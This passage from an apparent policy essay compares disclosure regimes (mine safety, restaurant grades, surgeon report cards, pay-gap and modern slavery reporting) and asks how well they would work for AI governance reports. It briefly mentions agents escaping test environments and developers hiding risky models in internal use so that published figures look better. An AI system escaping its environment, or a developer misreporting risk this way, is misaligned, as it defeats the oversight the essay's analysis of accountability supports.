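| Measurable outcome | Citations, injuries | Hygiene scores | Deaths after surgery | Difference in pay | None required |
| Standard format | Yes | Yes, a letter grade | Yes | Yes | No |
| Audience able to act | Investors | Diners | Patients | Staff, applicants, press | Few buyers can judge the statements |
| Independent checking | Government inspectors | County inspectors | State compiles the results | Companies calculate their own | None |
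| Penalty for silence | Breach of securities law | Display compulsory in most cities by the end of 1998 | Providers can't opt out | Legal duty; a public portal makes gaps easier to spot | Court order, apparently never used |
| Result | Fewer citations and injuries | Higher scores; no good evidence of less illness | Worse health for sicker patients | Smaller gap, though one study found this only in smaller firms | No significant improvement, according to campaigners |

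A disclosure rule with more of these features doesn't necessarily work better. The surgeons' report cards had nearly all of them and still did harm, while pay reporting seems to have had some effect with little outside checking. The cases also differ in too many other ways for anyone to tell which feature mattered most.

In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) analysed eighteen disclosure policies of a kind they call targeted transparency. They judged that such policies are frequently ineffective or even counterproductive, often because the information is incomplete, hard to understand or irrelevant to the people it should help. They think a successful policy has to provide accurate information, stay ahead of companies' efforts to find loopholes and focus on the needs of ordinary citizens.

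According to the Transparency Policy Project, disclosure changes behaviour in two steps. People who use the information change what they do, and the organisations that disclosed it then respond in order to compete. *The Effectiveness of Regulatory Disclosure Policies* (Weil, Fung and colleagues, 2006) adds the most important condition, which is that the information has to become part of the everyday decisions of both groups.

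Mine safety disclosure fits this pattern. Few people visited the regulator's website, but investors already read financial reports and managers already had to certify them. Modern slavery statements also fit, as a case where disclosure failed. Shoppers don't read them before buying a shirt, and companies can write them without changing how they choose suppliers.

Restaurant grades can't count as independent support for the theory, although they seem to fit it perfectly because diners see them at the door. Ho and colleagues note that the theory took its model of good disclosure from the Los Angeles evidence. The evidence on illness has since proved unreliable.

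The surgeons' report cards are a harder test of the theory. Hospitals clearly used them in their decisions, and patients ended up better matched to hospitals, but sicker patients still did worse. Turning away ill patients is the kind of loophole Fung and colleagues warn about, though loopholes are easier to recognise afterwards than to predict. The theory seems better at predicting whether people will respond to a disclosure than whether their response will help.

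Much of the evidence on disclosure by mines concerns professional investors, so it also fits poorly with the emphasis on ordinary citizens. This is good news for AI governance reports, which few ordinary citizens will ever read.

### How much carries over to AI

The first difficulty is measuring outcomes. Mine injuries are common enough to count, but the harms that AI companies' frameworks address are severe and, so far, rare. If AI caused one catastrophe every ten years on average and a reporting rule halved that rate, there would be a 22% chance of going thirty years without a catastrophe. That chance would be 5% if the rule had no effect, so even after thirty years without a catastrophe, we couldn't be sure that the rule worked.

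Hospital admissions for food poisoning are too irregular to be a reliable measure of the effect of disclosure rules. In an earlier version of their paper, Ho and colleagues explain that a few outbreaks cause most of these admissions, so sound methods can miss even a large effect.

Researchers would therefore have to study more frequent events, such as filters being triggered, agents escaping a test environment, or repairs missing their deadline. These are the AI equivalent of mine citations. Christensen and colleagues could check that injuries fell along with citations, but nobody can yet make the same check for AI. A company might reduce its reported failures for years without making a catastrophe less likely.

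A developer might also do what the surgeons did, by keeping a risky model off the market and using it only inside the company, where the published figures don't cover it. Its record on public models would improve while the risk moved to internal use. Dranove and colleagues avoided being misled by following every patient who might need surgery. A governance report should likewise cover every model the company runs, including those it never releases.

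A standard format is easier to arrange, but it is hard to keep for AI because tests go out of date, whereas a pay gap means much the same thing in 2026 as it did in 2018. Companies therefore need to run the old test alongside the new one for at least a year, as in the earlier example of a filter's entry. The number of exceptions granted, the dates when a control was off and the share of promised repairs completed would stay comparable for longer than any benchmark.

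The biggest problem with relying on customers to enforce safety commitments is probably that they have less personal stake in them than diners have in restaurant hygiene. A diner who avoids a dirty restaurant protects their own health, but a biologist who pays for an AI model with a weapons filter gets more refusals, and the protection goes mostly to strangers. Some customers may well prefer the company with the weaker filter, so a report that made the difference obvious could send that company more business.

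Mine investors, like AI investors, weren't the people who got hurt when safety failed, but they still reacted to safety disclosures, perhaps because they expected fines and closures or disliked owning dangerous mines. AI investors will have similar reasons to react only if a failed control leads to lawsuits, lost contracts or a public scandal.

One advantage for AI is that it has few large developers and many experts who want to read about them. These experts can work through a long list of controls, so simplicity matters less than it did in Los Angeles, where diners needed a single letter grade. Employees, evaluators, officials and journalists can then pass on what they find to people with more power over the company.

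However, the small number of companies makes the effect of disclosure harder to study. The British study could compare employers on either side of a threshold of 250 staff. The American AI laws set a threshold of $500 million in revenue, but far too few developers are near it for a similar comparison. Researchers may never have a convincing estimate of the effect for AI, and people will have to judge reports mainly by whether particular controls stayed in place.

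The mine rule made owners publish what government inspectors had found, rather than their own accounts of their safety. Inspectors visit every surface mine at least twice a year and every underground mine at least four times, and they can fine the owner or shut the mine. The 13% fall in injuries was the effect of publicity on top of these inspections and penalties. It would be a mistake to expect the same effect from a report in which a company describes its own controls and no inspector checks them.

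Outside evaluators and the coming Illinois audits could supply some of the missing outside checking. Until they cover most controls, a governance report will at best resemble pay-gap reporting, where companies calculate their own figures from payroll records that someone could check, and at worst a modern slavery statement.

The previous section explained why companies might voluntarily disclose even bad results, but restaurants in Maricopa County, Arizona, didn't behave that way. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) found that after the county made hygiene grades voluntary in 2011, only 58% of inspections led to a grade online. These restaurants had an inspector, a standard format and an easily understood grade, and many still chose not to disclose a grade.

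An AI company that skips its voluntary governance report faces no fine either. The missing report would be obvious, because there are only a handful of large developers to check, compared with thousands of companies for modern slavery statements. But people have known for years that many British companies don't publish these statements, and the government still hasn't taken any of those companies to court.
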